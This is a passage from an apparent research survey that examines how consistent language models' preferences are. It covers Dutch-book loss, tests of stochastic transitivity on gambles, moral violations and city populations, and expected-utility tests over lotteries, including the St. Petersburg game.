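As with the total money pump, the largest guaranteed loss equals the smallest departure from the exact standard. Here, L(p) is the smallest ε such that we can make an agent's probabilities coherent by changing each of them by at most ε. No set of bets at coherent probabilities guarantees a profit, and changing each price by at most ε adds at most ε to the profit per dollar staked, so the guaranteed loss is at most ε for any such ε. The duality theorem for linear programs gives the converse. Joshua's probabilities would have to move by 0.3 each, to 0.5 and 0.5.

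The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that agents who can't be fully coherent should still be approximately coherent, partly because moving straight toward the nearest coherent probabilities reduces Dutch-book losses and improves accuracy whatever happens. If Joshua raises both probabilities to 0.35, his loss per dollar falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and his total squared error falls from 0.68 to 0.545 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If he raises both to 0.5, the loss is zero and the error is 0.5.

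Konek objects that a smaller Dutch-book loss doesn't mean better decisions. Suppose Joshua knows that a coin lands heads 20 percent of the time. He can choose an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, or one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he relies on his probability of 0.2 for heads, he takes the second option, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he first changes his probabilities to 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, he takes the first option, which is worth 3.8 on average. This change makes him immune to Dutch books but leads him to a worse choice.

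Joshua would do better to keep 0.2 for heads and raise his probability for tails toward 0.8. Even at 0.2 and 0.794, where he is still slightly exploitable, he would decide at least as well as with 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two bets on the coin, and sometimes better. Konek proposes replacing Dutch-book loss with a measure of how much utility an agent loses across many decisions by acting on its probabilities. He proves that, for an event and its negation, some move toward coherence is then guaranteed to improve both accuracy and decisions, provided the measures of accuracy and decision quality are similar enough. He only partly defends this assumption.

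In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic accepts the Dutch-book argument for reducing incoherence but objects to ranking agents by their distance from coherence. Two incoherent agents might toss a coin once and update their beliefs about its bias by Bayes' rule. The agent that was closer to coherence stays closer if the coin lands heads but ends up further away than the other if it lands tails, although both updated in the same way. Babic concludes that the ranking depends too much on luck. His objection relies on how incoherent agents should update, which is unsettled. He doesn't rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 after the toss, because that would erase the incoherence he wants to compare.

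### Prices, quantities and A-or-B answers

These measures all need data that include amounts. The total money pump and the money pump index require prices and the quantities the agent chose at those prices. Dutch-book loss requires stated probabilities that can serve as prices for bets.

Andrews describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods, in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average Afriat index was above 0.997 in every task, higher than for people in similar experiments. But Andrews notes that the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that more goods would make it more demanding. Andrews also recommends giving a model the same role throughout such a test, since there is no clear reason for its choices in different roles to fit one utility function. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large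 Language Models* (2025) repeats Chen and colleagues' risk and social-preference tasks with four newer models, giving each model 25 budgets per simulation.

The A-or-B answers behind a Thurstonian fit contain neither prices nor quantities. The theorem of Lanier and colleagues also covers choices of a single item, and even choice probabilities, as long as the options have prices. For example, suppose a language model buys a pen for $5 when a mug costs $3, and later buys the mug for $5 when the pen costs $3. It spent $10 on two items it could have bought for $6, so the total money pump is $4. Without the prices, the same two answers are just one choice of each item, which looks like indifference, and no loss can be calculated from them.

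## Tests of transitivity in language models

Testing transitivity requires only repeated choices between pairs of options, not prices or quantities. Several research groups have run such tests on language models, using items including gambles, moral violations and the populations of cities.

### Gambles from experiments on people

Song and colleagues gave ten Llama models the kind of gambles that Tversky had used with Harvard students. The six Llama 2 and four Llama 3 models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, which only continue text, and half had further training as chat assistants. The researchers used five sets of five gambles and showed each pair within a set in both orders. They wrote the odds and prizes in six formats and repeated every question with ten random seeds, for 60,000 trials in all. Pooling the two orders gave 20 answers per model for each pair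 in each format.

Song and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the same data. One model required either weak stochastic transitivity or a mixture of rankings, and the other allowed any choice probabilities. They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as a violation. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were that low, ten for the mixture and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat-tuned models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Wording also mattered, since six of the 11 occurred in the one format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

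The base models' lack of violations is weaker evidence of transitivity than it seems. With five options, about 12 percent of all possible combinations of choice probabilities satisfy the weak condition, and about 5 percent could come from a mixture of rankings. If the rival model assigns every combination the same prior probability, the Bayes factor for each condition is its posterior probability divided by its prior probability of 12 or 5 percent. If a language model always picks whichever gamble comes first, pooling the two orders gives a 10–10 split for every pair. The Bayes factor is then about 19 for the mixture, close to its maximum of 20, and 1 for the weak condition, which favors neither side.

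Song and colleagues found that the base models consistently favored the mixture, as this imaginary model would. They suggest that chat training may have caused the violations by making answers more variable. It may instead have caused them by making answers more decisive, since choice probabilities near one half can't violate the triangle condition.

Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to find violations of weak stochastic transitivity isn't evidence that it holds. Toyoda's test assumes that the condition fails somewhere, and rejects that assumption only if every triad is clearly transitive. With 20 answers per pair and a 5 percent significance level, the top option in each triad has to beat the bottom one at least 15 times, and the other two pairs have to be fairly clear as well. A model that guesses would almost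 never pass, but a long ranking with many near-ties would probably fail too, even if it were perfectly transitive, because a few close neighbors are enough to make the test inconclusive.

### Moral choices with exact probabilities

Sampling error disappears if researchers read a model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, did this with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt gave one-sentence descriptions of two moral violations and asked which was worse. One pair was a boy trapping stray cats to kill them and a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" before the model produced any reasoning.

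The violations represented seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. There were six groups of seven violations, from most to least severe, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders without pooling them. This gave 12 choice sets per model, each with 21 probabilities. They checked every set against three conditions:

- A single ranking predicts every majority choice, which is the weak condition.
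- A single ranking predicts every choice with a probability of at least 0.9.
- Some mixture of rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities.

| Model | Single ranking | Single ranking at 0.9 | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

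The majority choices form a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, far above the 0.24 percent expected if a model decided each of the 21 pairs by coin flip. The other 24 sets each contain at least one cycle.

The mixture condition is harder to interpret because the test has almost no tolerance for error. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.999, and A over C with probability 0.997. The triangle condition fails because 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.997 = 1.001, which exceeds the limit of 1, although nobody would notice the inconsistency in practice. The number of failures doesn't show how many of the 47 sets failed by such small margins.

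Position bias could also explain some of the cycles, because each set presents every pair in only one order. For example, suppose a model assigns badness scores of 0, 1.5 and 3 to violations X, Y and Z, and adds 2 points to whichever comes first. If the prompts always list violations alphabetically, the model picks X as worse than Y (2 to 1.5), Y as worse than Z (3.5 to 3), and Z as worse than X (3 to 2), which is a cycle even though the underlying scores never change.

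Reversing the order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. For one group of violations, Grok ranked the physical-care violation worst in one order and second to last in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the weak condition and the mixture condition. These included Gemini, although none of its separate sets fitted a mixture. Averaging can produce a fit even when the separate sets have none, and it always produces one when they all fit, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. The researchers call the result an aggregation artifact and state that the pooled rankings match none of the separate ones. In their results, however, GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking in both orders of the fourth group.

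This average is taken over both the two orders and the six groups. Averaging over the orders reduces position bias, but averaging over the groups treats answers about different events, such as a boy trapping cats and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler, as answers about the same option. Mazeika and colleagues pool only the two orders in their fits, since each of their outcomes keeps the same description throughout. Averaging the two orders within each group would show how many of the cycles come from position bias.

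### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues present the largest challenge to the idea of a single noisy ranking. They tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks have correct answers and ask which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. They asked about all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings, and labeled the options with random letters.

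Their statistic measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by average win rate. For each triad in which A ranks above B and B above C, the deficit is how far P(AC) falls below the larger of P(AB) and P(BC), or zero if it doesn't. The statistic is the average deficit over all triads.

Sampling noise alone produces some deficit. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task, including the factual tasks.

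To rule out effects of wording and order, they repeated the test for each of the eight combinations. The average deficit still exceeded the baseline every time, but by very different amounts. The median excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, 1.2 points for GPT-OSS 20B on jokes, and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

Within a single order, position bias alone can create violations, as it does for X, Y and Z. The main analysis removes a constant bias by averaging the two orders, but it also pools four wordings that might produce different rankings. Averaging the two orders within a single wording would avoid both problems.

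Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Their mixture model has up to five components, each a Bradley–Terry scale with its own scores and some probability of choosing at random. They summarize the result as an effective number of components, which is 2 when two components are equally common and about 1.4 when one accounts for 90 percent of answers and the other for 10 percent.

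| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 (poor convergence) | 2.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 (poor convergence) | 4.86 |

For comparison, the human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, which come from many different people, gave 2.57.

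The exact numbers may be unreliable. Four of the 28 fits to language models converged poorly, meaning that the sampling algorithm had not settled on a reliable answer. Two of these are in the table, and the others were Qwen 2.5 14B on the Moral Machine and Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives. The researchers also fitted the mixture model to artificial data with known components, and it recovered them less accurately when there were five. Values such as 4.86 and 4.89 are close to the model's maximum of five, so they are better read as "many components" than as precise estimates.

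On factual tasks, differences between components can reflect confusion about particular items. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but it ranks third in two of DeepSeek-R1's components, which together account for 41 percent of answers, and 41st in the most common component. This looks more like an unstable belief about Denver than a conflict of values, and unstable beliefs could also explain some violations on the other tasks.

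On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture usually predicted choice probabilities at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. The gain was small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though some models had several effective components there. A mixture of several rankings can't explain every violation. OLMo 3 7B had an excess deficit of 7.7 points on half-lives, but the mixture model found only one component.

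### What the rejection of strong transitivity covers

This test is evidence against a model with a single utility scale and equal, independent noise, but not necessarily against one that lets the noise variance differ between options, as the model of Mazeika and colleagues does.

A hypothetical language model always follows a fixed ranking of 49 items. A 50th item has such a large variance that it wins about half the time against each of the others, which puts it in the middle by average win rate. In a triad of this item and two others that are both above it or both below it, the model always chooses the higher-ranked of those two, but decides between either of them and the noisy item almost at random, so the deficit is 0.5. About half of the triads that include the noisy item are of this kind, and 6 percent of all triads include it, so the average deficit across all triads is about 1.5 percentage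 points.

With nine such items out of 50, the average would be about 9 points. This is only roughly comparable with the published figures, because Chawla and colleagues subtract the deficit that their simulations produce. Still, a few unusually noisy items could account for a substantial share of the violations. A city that a model knows little about might well be such an item.

Correlated noise is another possibility. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish it from several rankings unless they model the correlations explicitly.

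Majority cycles are stronger evidence, because a Thurstonian model can't produce them, whatever its variances and correlations. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. However, a single example selected from 19,600 triads could be partly due to chance, and their main test doesn't count such cycles separately. Their second statistic, labelled MST, measures departures from the Bradley–Terry rule for multiplying odds rather than from moderate stochastic transitivity.

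A more decisive test would fit the free-variance Thurstonian model to the same answers and simulate new data sets from it, with the same number of answers per pair. Researchers could then compare the number of majority cycles in the real and simulated data, as well as the average amount by which choices fall short of the moderate condition, which the model's choice probabilities must satisfy. If either were significantly higher in the real data, unequal noise wouldn't be enough to explain the answers.

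If the real data had no more violations of the moderate condition than the simulated data, a mixture of several rankings would still be possible, since a mixture can also satisfy that condition. Choosing between the two models would then require comparing how well they predict probabilities for pairs left out of the fitting. So far, Chawla and colleagues have compared the mixture only with single scales that give every item the same noise.

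The moral-principles study covers Thurstonian models with free variances, because its mixture condition allows the utilities to have any joint distribution. A Thurstonian model must satisfy both this condition and the weak transitivity condition, and only 13 of the 60 choice sets satisfy both. The other 47 therefore can't come exactly from any Thurstonian model. But this count includes the effects of position bias and failures by tiny margins, so it doesn't show that a Thurstonian model would be a poor approximation after averaging over the two presentation orders.

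### Choices between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster found much higher consistency when the options differed in only two numbers. They asked 12 language models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They scored the models on several indices named after axioms, and corrected most of these indices for position bias. Each index has a maximum of 1.

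The transitivity index covers triads in which the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. It is the share of these triads in which the third choice is consistent with the chain, here A over C. A model choosing at random would score 0.5. Four models scored 1.000: Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. All other models scored at least 0.957.

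Portfolios like these make transitivity easy because, unlike moral violations and jokes, they have an obvious scale. A model that scores each portfolio by applying a fixed formula to its return and risk will never produce a cycle, and the models seem to do something close to this. For the seven open-weight models, a formula that rewards return and penalizes risk explained between 89 and 98 percent of the variation in how strongly they favored one portfolio over the other.

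The other two indices have less to do with the vNM axioms than their names suggest:

- **Completeness** is the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on offer. Scores ranged from 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.000. This measures whether the model follows the answer format, and a model could score 1.000 without being able to compare the portfolios in any meaningful sense.
- **Continuity** concerns a model that prefers portfolio A to B and B to C. The researchers changed C into A in small steps and checked whether the model's preference switched along the way. Every model scored 1.000, but a switch is nearly inevitable if the first step is close to C and the last is close to A. The steps also change the stated return and risk, whereas vNM continuity concerns the probability of getting A rather than C.

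Buchanan and Foster also offered the models two identical portfolios, where the only reasonable attitude is indifference. GPT-4o and most of the other models each put almost all their probability on one label. This gives some support to the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that a model can express indifference by always choosing the same letter. It doesn't show that a model that keeps choosing the same letter must be indifferent.

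Like the Llama and moral-principles experiments, this one required an immediate one-token answer. Models might choose more consistently if they reasoned first. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the vNM axioms, but substantially fewer when models used more reasoning tokens. In the experiments by Chawla and colleagues, two small models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B, reasoned before answering, but both still violated strong transitivity on every task.

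### How an accurate fit can fail a test

Unlike fit accuracy, tests of stochastic transitivity depend on how often an option wins. In the example from Regenwetter and colleagues, the ranking A, B, C predicts all of the second adviser's majority choices, an accuracy of 100 percent, yet no Thurstonian model could produce that adviser's choice probabilities.

In 23 of the 60 choice sets in the moral-principles data, a single ranking predicts all 21 majority choices, but no random utility model reproduces the choice probabilities. This is true of at least one set in which GPT-5.2 chooses the higher-ranked option in every pair with a probability of at least 0.9.

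Rare errors also affect the two measures differently. Accuracy is an average, so one wrong prediction among 1,225 pairs lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if a fitted model gives x a 95 percent chance of beating y, and x is chosen in only one of 20 answers, the probability of a result that extreme under the model is less than one in 10²³. That single pair is enough to reject the fitted model, even if its accuracy is 99.9 percent.

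With enough data, even very small departures from transitivity become statistically significant. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess deficit on city populations was only 0.02 percentage points, but it was significant at the 5 percent level. A single ranking describes those choices well for most practical purposes. It describes OLMo's choices on the Moral Machine less well, since the excess there was 9.2 points. The size of a violation is therefore more informative than whether a test detects one.

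In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) found the opposite combination, a less accurate fit with few cycles. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose the film they preferred from each pair, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. A Bradley–Terry fit predicted only 69 to 83 percent of held-out choices, partly because the researchers chose many pairs of films with similar scores. But only 3.8 to 12.7 percent of triads were cyclic, compared with 16.1 to 19.9 percent in data simulated from the fitted scores, so the models' choices were more transitive than the noisy utility model implied.

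Jee and Shaw found the same pattern for the moderate and strong conditions, the reverse of what Chawla and colleagues found for the strong one. The difference may be partly due to how each group modeled noise. Jee and Shaw set the temperature to 0, and the models gave the same answer to a repeated question at least 96 percent of the time on average. Their simulation drew each answer at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it probably contained more noise than the models did. Chawla and colleagues sampled at each model's default temperature and fitted the noise curve to the observed choice rates. Whether a language model appears more or less transitive than chance would predict can therefore depend on the noise model used for comparison.

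## Tests of expected utility over lotteries in language models

An agent can rank all outcomes without cycles and still rank lotteries over them inconsistently. To test whether a lottery's value equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, researchers need numerical values for the outcomes, but a Thurstonian fit produces a different kind of number from the utilities in the vNM theorem.

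### Noise and risk put utility on different scales

Choice errors determine the spacing of Thurstonian means, while trade-offs between risks determine the spacing of vNM utilities. Neither theory guarantees that the two spacings agree.

Suppose an agent ranks gambles by their expected amount of money, which satisfies all four vNM axioms, but how often it confuses two amounts depends only on their ratio. For example, it confuses $10 with $20 as often as $1,000 with $2,000. Its Thurstonian means then follow the logarithm of the amount. If $10 has a mean of 0 and each doubling adds one unit, $40 has a mean of 2 and $160 has a mean of 4.

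Taking logarithms preserves the ranking of the three amounts but not their averages. This agent values a coin flip between $10 and $160 at $85, so the flip's Thurstonian mean is about 3.1. The two outcomes' means average only 2, which is also the mean for $40. The gap of 1.1 looks like a violation of expected utility, although the agent's majority choices follow expected utility exactly.

Suppose every option's Thurstonian mean is h(u), where u is its vNM utility and h is any increasing function. The majority choices then satisfy the axioms, but each lottery's mean equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' means only if h is a straight line, so a mismatch doesn't prove a violation. If the two were equal for every lottery, the Thurstonian means would be a vNM utility function for the majority choices, which would prove that those choices satisfy the axioms.

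Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utility of N units of a good, such as N lives saved, often follows a·ln(N) + b closely. Under a noisy utility model, this means that a language model distinguishes 10 lives from 20 about as reliably as 100 from 200, if the variances are similar. If the curve also described the model's attitude to risk, the model would be indifferent between saving 40 people for certain and a coin flip between saving 10 and saving 160, but only questions about lotteries can establish this.

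The first version of the study described the utility function of complete and transitive preferences as unique up to positive affine transformations, which change only the zero and the unit. The revised version allows any monotonic transformation, which is correct for those two axioms, so the axioms alone don't determine any averages to compare. In the study's lottery tests, the assumption of normal noise determines those averages.

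Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating utilities from lotteries alone. The agent in the example is indifferent between $40 and a 20 percent chance of $160 with $10 otherwise, so if $10 has utility 0 and $160 has utility 1, $40 has utility 0.2. Researchers can then test this estimate by checking whether the agent is also indifferent between an even chance of $40 or $10 and a 10 percent chance of $160 with $10 otherwise, as expected utility implies.

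### The lottery tests of Mazeika and colleagues

Mazeika and colleagues used two kinds of lottery. An explicit lottery states its probabilities, as in "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". An implicit lottery is an uncertain event whose probabilities the model must estimate, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, where any of several candidates could be the winner. The researchers estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for other options, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes.

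The mean absolute difference was smaller in more capable models. Its correlation with MMLU score was −0.87 for explicit lotteries and −0.68 for implicit ones. In the conference version, the difference for explicit lotteries ranges from about 1.0 for the weakest models to about 0.3 for the strongest. For implicit lotteries, it is between about 0.2 and 0.8.

The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so an error of 0.3 is about 5 percent of the range. This percentage understates the error, because most outcomes have utilities near the middle. Suppose the utilities have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each lottery is a coin flip between two outcomes picked at random. A model that gave lotteries values unrelated to their outcomes would have an average error of about 0.98. A model that ignored the probabilities and valued every lottery at its better outcome would have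 an average error of 0.56. An error of 0.3 is clearly smaller than both, but not close to zero.

The comparison depends on which lotteries the researchers used. If a lottery's outcomes are close in value, any estimate between them gives a small error, so a model could do well without weighing probabilities. Lotteries between very good and very bad outcomes are a stricter test.

Part of the error also comes from estimation. If every fitted mean had a standard error of 0.2, the measured error for a coin flip would average about 0.2 even for a perfect expected-utility maximizer. Weaker models give noisier answers, which probably makes their fitted means less precise. Some of the improvement with scale could therefore come from more precise estimates rather than from better weighing of probabilities.

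Implicit lotteries test a model's beliefs and utilities together. If the utility of a Democratic victory lies anywhere between those of the best and worst candidates, some set of probabilities makes it equal to the weighted average of the candidates' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues take the results for these lotteries as evidence that models do more than plug stated probabilities into a formula, but the test is only as strong as the evidence that the model holds the probabilities used in the calculation.

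### How noise can imitate a violation of independence

The Allais choices illustrate another problem with testing independence directly. In the first pair, people usually choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $4,000. In the second pair, the chances fall to 25 percent for $3,000 and 20 percent for $4,000, and people usually switch to the $4,000 gamble. Economists call this switch the common ratio effect.

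*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) examines how different kinds of noise affect this test. Suppose an agent calculates each lottery's expected utility correctly, then adds independent noise to each one. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, but the noise stays the same size.

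If the difference in the first pair equals one standard deviation of the combined noise, the agent chooses $3,000 with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent. In the second pair the probability is Φ(0.25), or 60 percent. An agent that answers each question once shows the common ratio effect 34 percent of the time and the opposite switch 10 percent of the time. Noise alone produces this asymmetry, even though it looks like a systematic violation of independence.

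In the random expected utility model of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, the agent first draws random utilities for the prizes, then uses those draws to calculate the expected utility of both lotteries. It takes the $3,000 option if the utility of $3,000 exceeds 80 percent of the utility of $4,000. Multiplying both sides by a quarter doesn't change which is larger, so the probability of choosing the $3,000 option is the same in both pairs.

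| | Chooses $3,000 when it is certain | Chooses $3,000 when its chance is 25% | Same probability? | Same majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with additive noise | 84% | 60% | No | Yes |
| Random expected utility | 84% | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| People in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment | 80% | 35% | No | No |

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend comparing majority choices rather than exact probabilities, because additive noise can pull a probability toward 50 percent but not past it. They applied this test to 143 experiments on people. A survey had found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78 percent of them. The majority test found the effect in 41 percent and the reverse effect in 7 percent. In newer experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, which used a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the common ratio effect and its reverse each appeared in about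 10 percent of cases.

McGranaghan and colleagues had proposed a different solution, which was to ask people what amounts of money would make two options equally good. They found no systematic common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that, with additive noise, expected utility is compatible with a very wide range of average valuations, so the averages are weak evidence about whether people follow it.

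The majority test can wrongly reject expected utility when choices come from several sources. Suppose 60 percent of answers come from a source that favors a certain $3,000 by two standard deviations of noise, and 40 percent from one that favors the $4,000 gamble by ten. In total, 59 percent of answers choose the $3,000. Dividing both chances of winning by four shrinks the differences to 0.5 and 2.5 standard deviations, and the share choosing $3,000 falls to 42 percent. The majority switches even though both sources follow expected utility with additive noise. This could happen in a group of people, or in a language model that uses different rankings on different occasions.

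A model with independent fluctuations draws a lottery's utility separately from the utilities of its outcomes. The utilities drawn in a single query therefore almost never satisfy expected utility, although their means can. Under random expected utility, a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities drawn for its outcomes, so it is correlated with them. For a coin flip between two outcomes whose utilities vary independently with equal variance, the correlation with each outcome is 0.71. If a language model chooses this way, the independence assumption in the Thurstonian fit of Mazeika and colleagues is wrong for lotteries.

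Language models allow a sharper test because researchers can often read their choice probabilities directly. Sampling tokens produces logistic noise. An additive model with this noise predicts that the log-odds of choosing $3,000 in the second pair will be a quarter of those in the first. Random expected utility predicts equal log-odds, and a genuine preference reversal changes their sign. Averaging the log-odds over both presentation orders would remove any constant position bias.

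### Axiom tests with and without reasoning

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four vNM axioms on several families of language models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent", and the score for each axiom was the share of cases that satisfied it. Models that reasoned before answering scored higher across model families and sizes.

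The tests of continuity and independence are easier to pass than the axioms are to satisfy. In a continuity question, the model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. The researchers raised p from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five percentage points and expected the model to switch to the gamble once. A model that rejected any risk of getting only $10 would violate continuity but still pass the test, because it would switch once, at 100 percent.

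One independence question compares a 67 percent chance of $30 with a 67 percent chance of $20, where both options pay $10 otherwise. Anyone who wants more money would choose the first option, and theories that reject independence, such as cumulative prospect theory, predict the same choice. The prompts for both axioms also told the models to maximize their monetary gain, so a high score shows that a model can follow that instruction but doesn't show that its own preferences satisfy the axioms.

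In a separate experiment without such an instruction, the researchers had models choose between a certain amount from $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30 to 70 percent chance of winning. The gamble's expected value was within 15 percent of the certain amount. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value when it reasoned first. Its fitted utility was almost linear in money, and it weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated. When models didn't reason, their choices often depended little on expected value.

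This is better evidence for expected utility than the axiom scores, at least for small gambles over money. But such gambles have an obvious formula, and a model that applies it may have no comparable way to weigh outcomes that aren't in dollars. A model's reasoning also doesn't always match its choice. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, its reasoning ended with the conclusion that it should answer "Indifferent" because it can't actually choose, but it then answered "B", the $30 option.

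Tak and colleagues also tested ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities. The models chose between an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls and one with an unknown mixture. Most models nearly always picked the known urn. These choices are compatible with subjective expected utility, in which an agent uses its own probabilities when none are stated. The winning color was always red, so an agent that believed the unknown urn was 49 percent red would choose the same way. To rule out this explanation, researchers would also have to offer bets on the other color. An agent that preferred the known urn for both bets would have to believe that each color made up less than half of the unknown urn, which is impossible.

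Changing the prompt altered preferences much more than it altered the axiom scores. When told to act afraid, Qwen3-4B rejected almost every gamble, but its overall score fell only modestly. A model can therefore satisfy the axioms about equally well under two prompts that give it very different attitudes to risk.

### Predicting choices between gambles

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted a utility function for money with only a few parameters and used it to calculate each gamble's expected utility from its prizes and probabilities. They modeled the probability of choosing the riskier gamble as a logistic function of the difference between the two gambles' utilities, which is expected utility with additive noise. This model is more restrictive than Thurstone's, which fits a separate mean utility for each lottery.

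The test used randomly generated pairs of gambles, some with equal expected returns and some with different ones, and tried many kinds of utility function. The table shows how often the best function predicted a model's choices on new pairs.

| Model | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 73.7% |
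| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% |

These models are all small, but the accuracies vary widely. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers should check the fit before interpreting a utility function, since a curve that predicts 60 percent of choices is a poor guide to a model's attitude to risk. The accuracies also need to be compared with a baseline. If a model took the safer gamble 80 percent of the time, always predicting the safer gamble would be 80 percent accurate without any utility function.

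An Epstein–Zin function, which economists designed for decisions over time, fit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct best. For one-off gambles, the usual Epstein–Zin formula gives the same ranking as an expected-utility function but different gaps in utility between the gambles. It may therefore fit better because it describes the noise in the model's choices more accurately, rather than the ranking.

A model trained to reason had the lowest score, whereas Tak and colleagues found that reasoning brought choices closer to expected value. The two studies used different models and gambles, so the conflict may not be general. Still, the low score shows that training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that a simple utility function will predict its choices.

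### The St. Petersburg game

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence against a single utility function in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. They asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Every possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, but people usually offer only a few dollars.

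Most of the models also made small offers. Of the 28 models, 26 gave a finite amount at a temperature of 0.7, with a median of $10, and 25 did so at a temperature of 0, with a median of $20. An expected-utility maximizer could make such offers if each extra dollar added less utility than the one before, which is how Daniel Bernoulli explained the St. Petersburg paradox in the 18th century.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which made its expected value $21. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models offered exactly $21, and 25 did at the lower temperature. The median offer for the original game was $10, so at least 11 models must have offered $10 or less for the original game and $21 for the shortened one.

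No utility function that increases with money can explain that pair of offers. The shortened game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so it can't be worth more. Huang and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from humanlike caution to calculation. The models probably did the arithmetic when it had a finite answer and otherwise gave an amount that sounded reasonable. Their offers also shifted only slightly or inconsistently when the prompt changed the player's wealth from $100 to $10,000.

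Both games involve only money and stated probabilities, like the gambles on which Qwen3-4B closely followed expected value. A utility function that fits a model's choices on one set of gambles therefore may not fit its choices on another.

### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

Some researchers measure how closely an agent follows expected utility instead of asking whether it passes a test. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, does this with a single number, α, in the choice rule

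P(choose r) = exp(α·η_r) / Σ_s exp(α·η_s),

where η_r is the subjective expected utility of option r and the sum covers all available options. When α is 0, the agent chooses at random. As α grows toward infinity, it always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The utilities of the best and worst consequences are fixed, so that changing the unit of utility can't change α.

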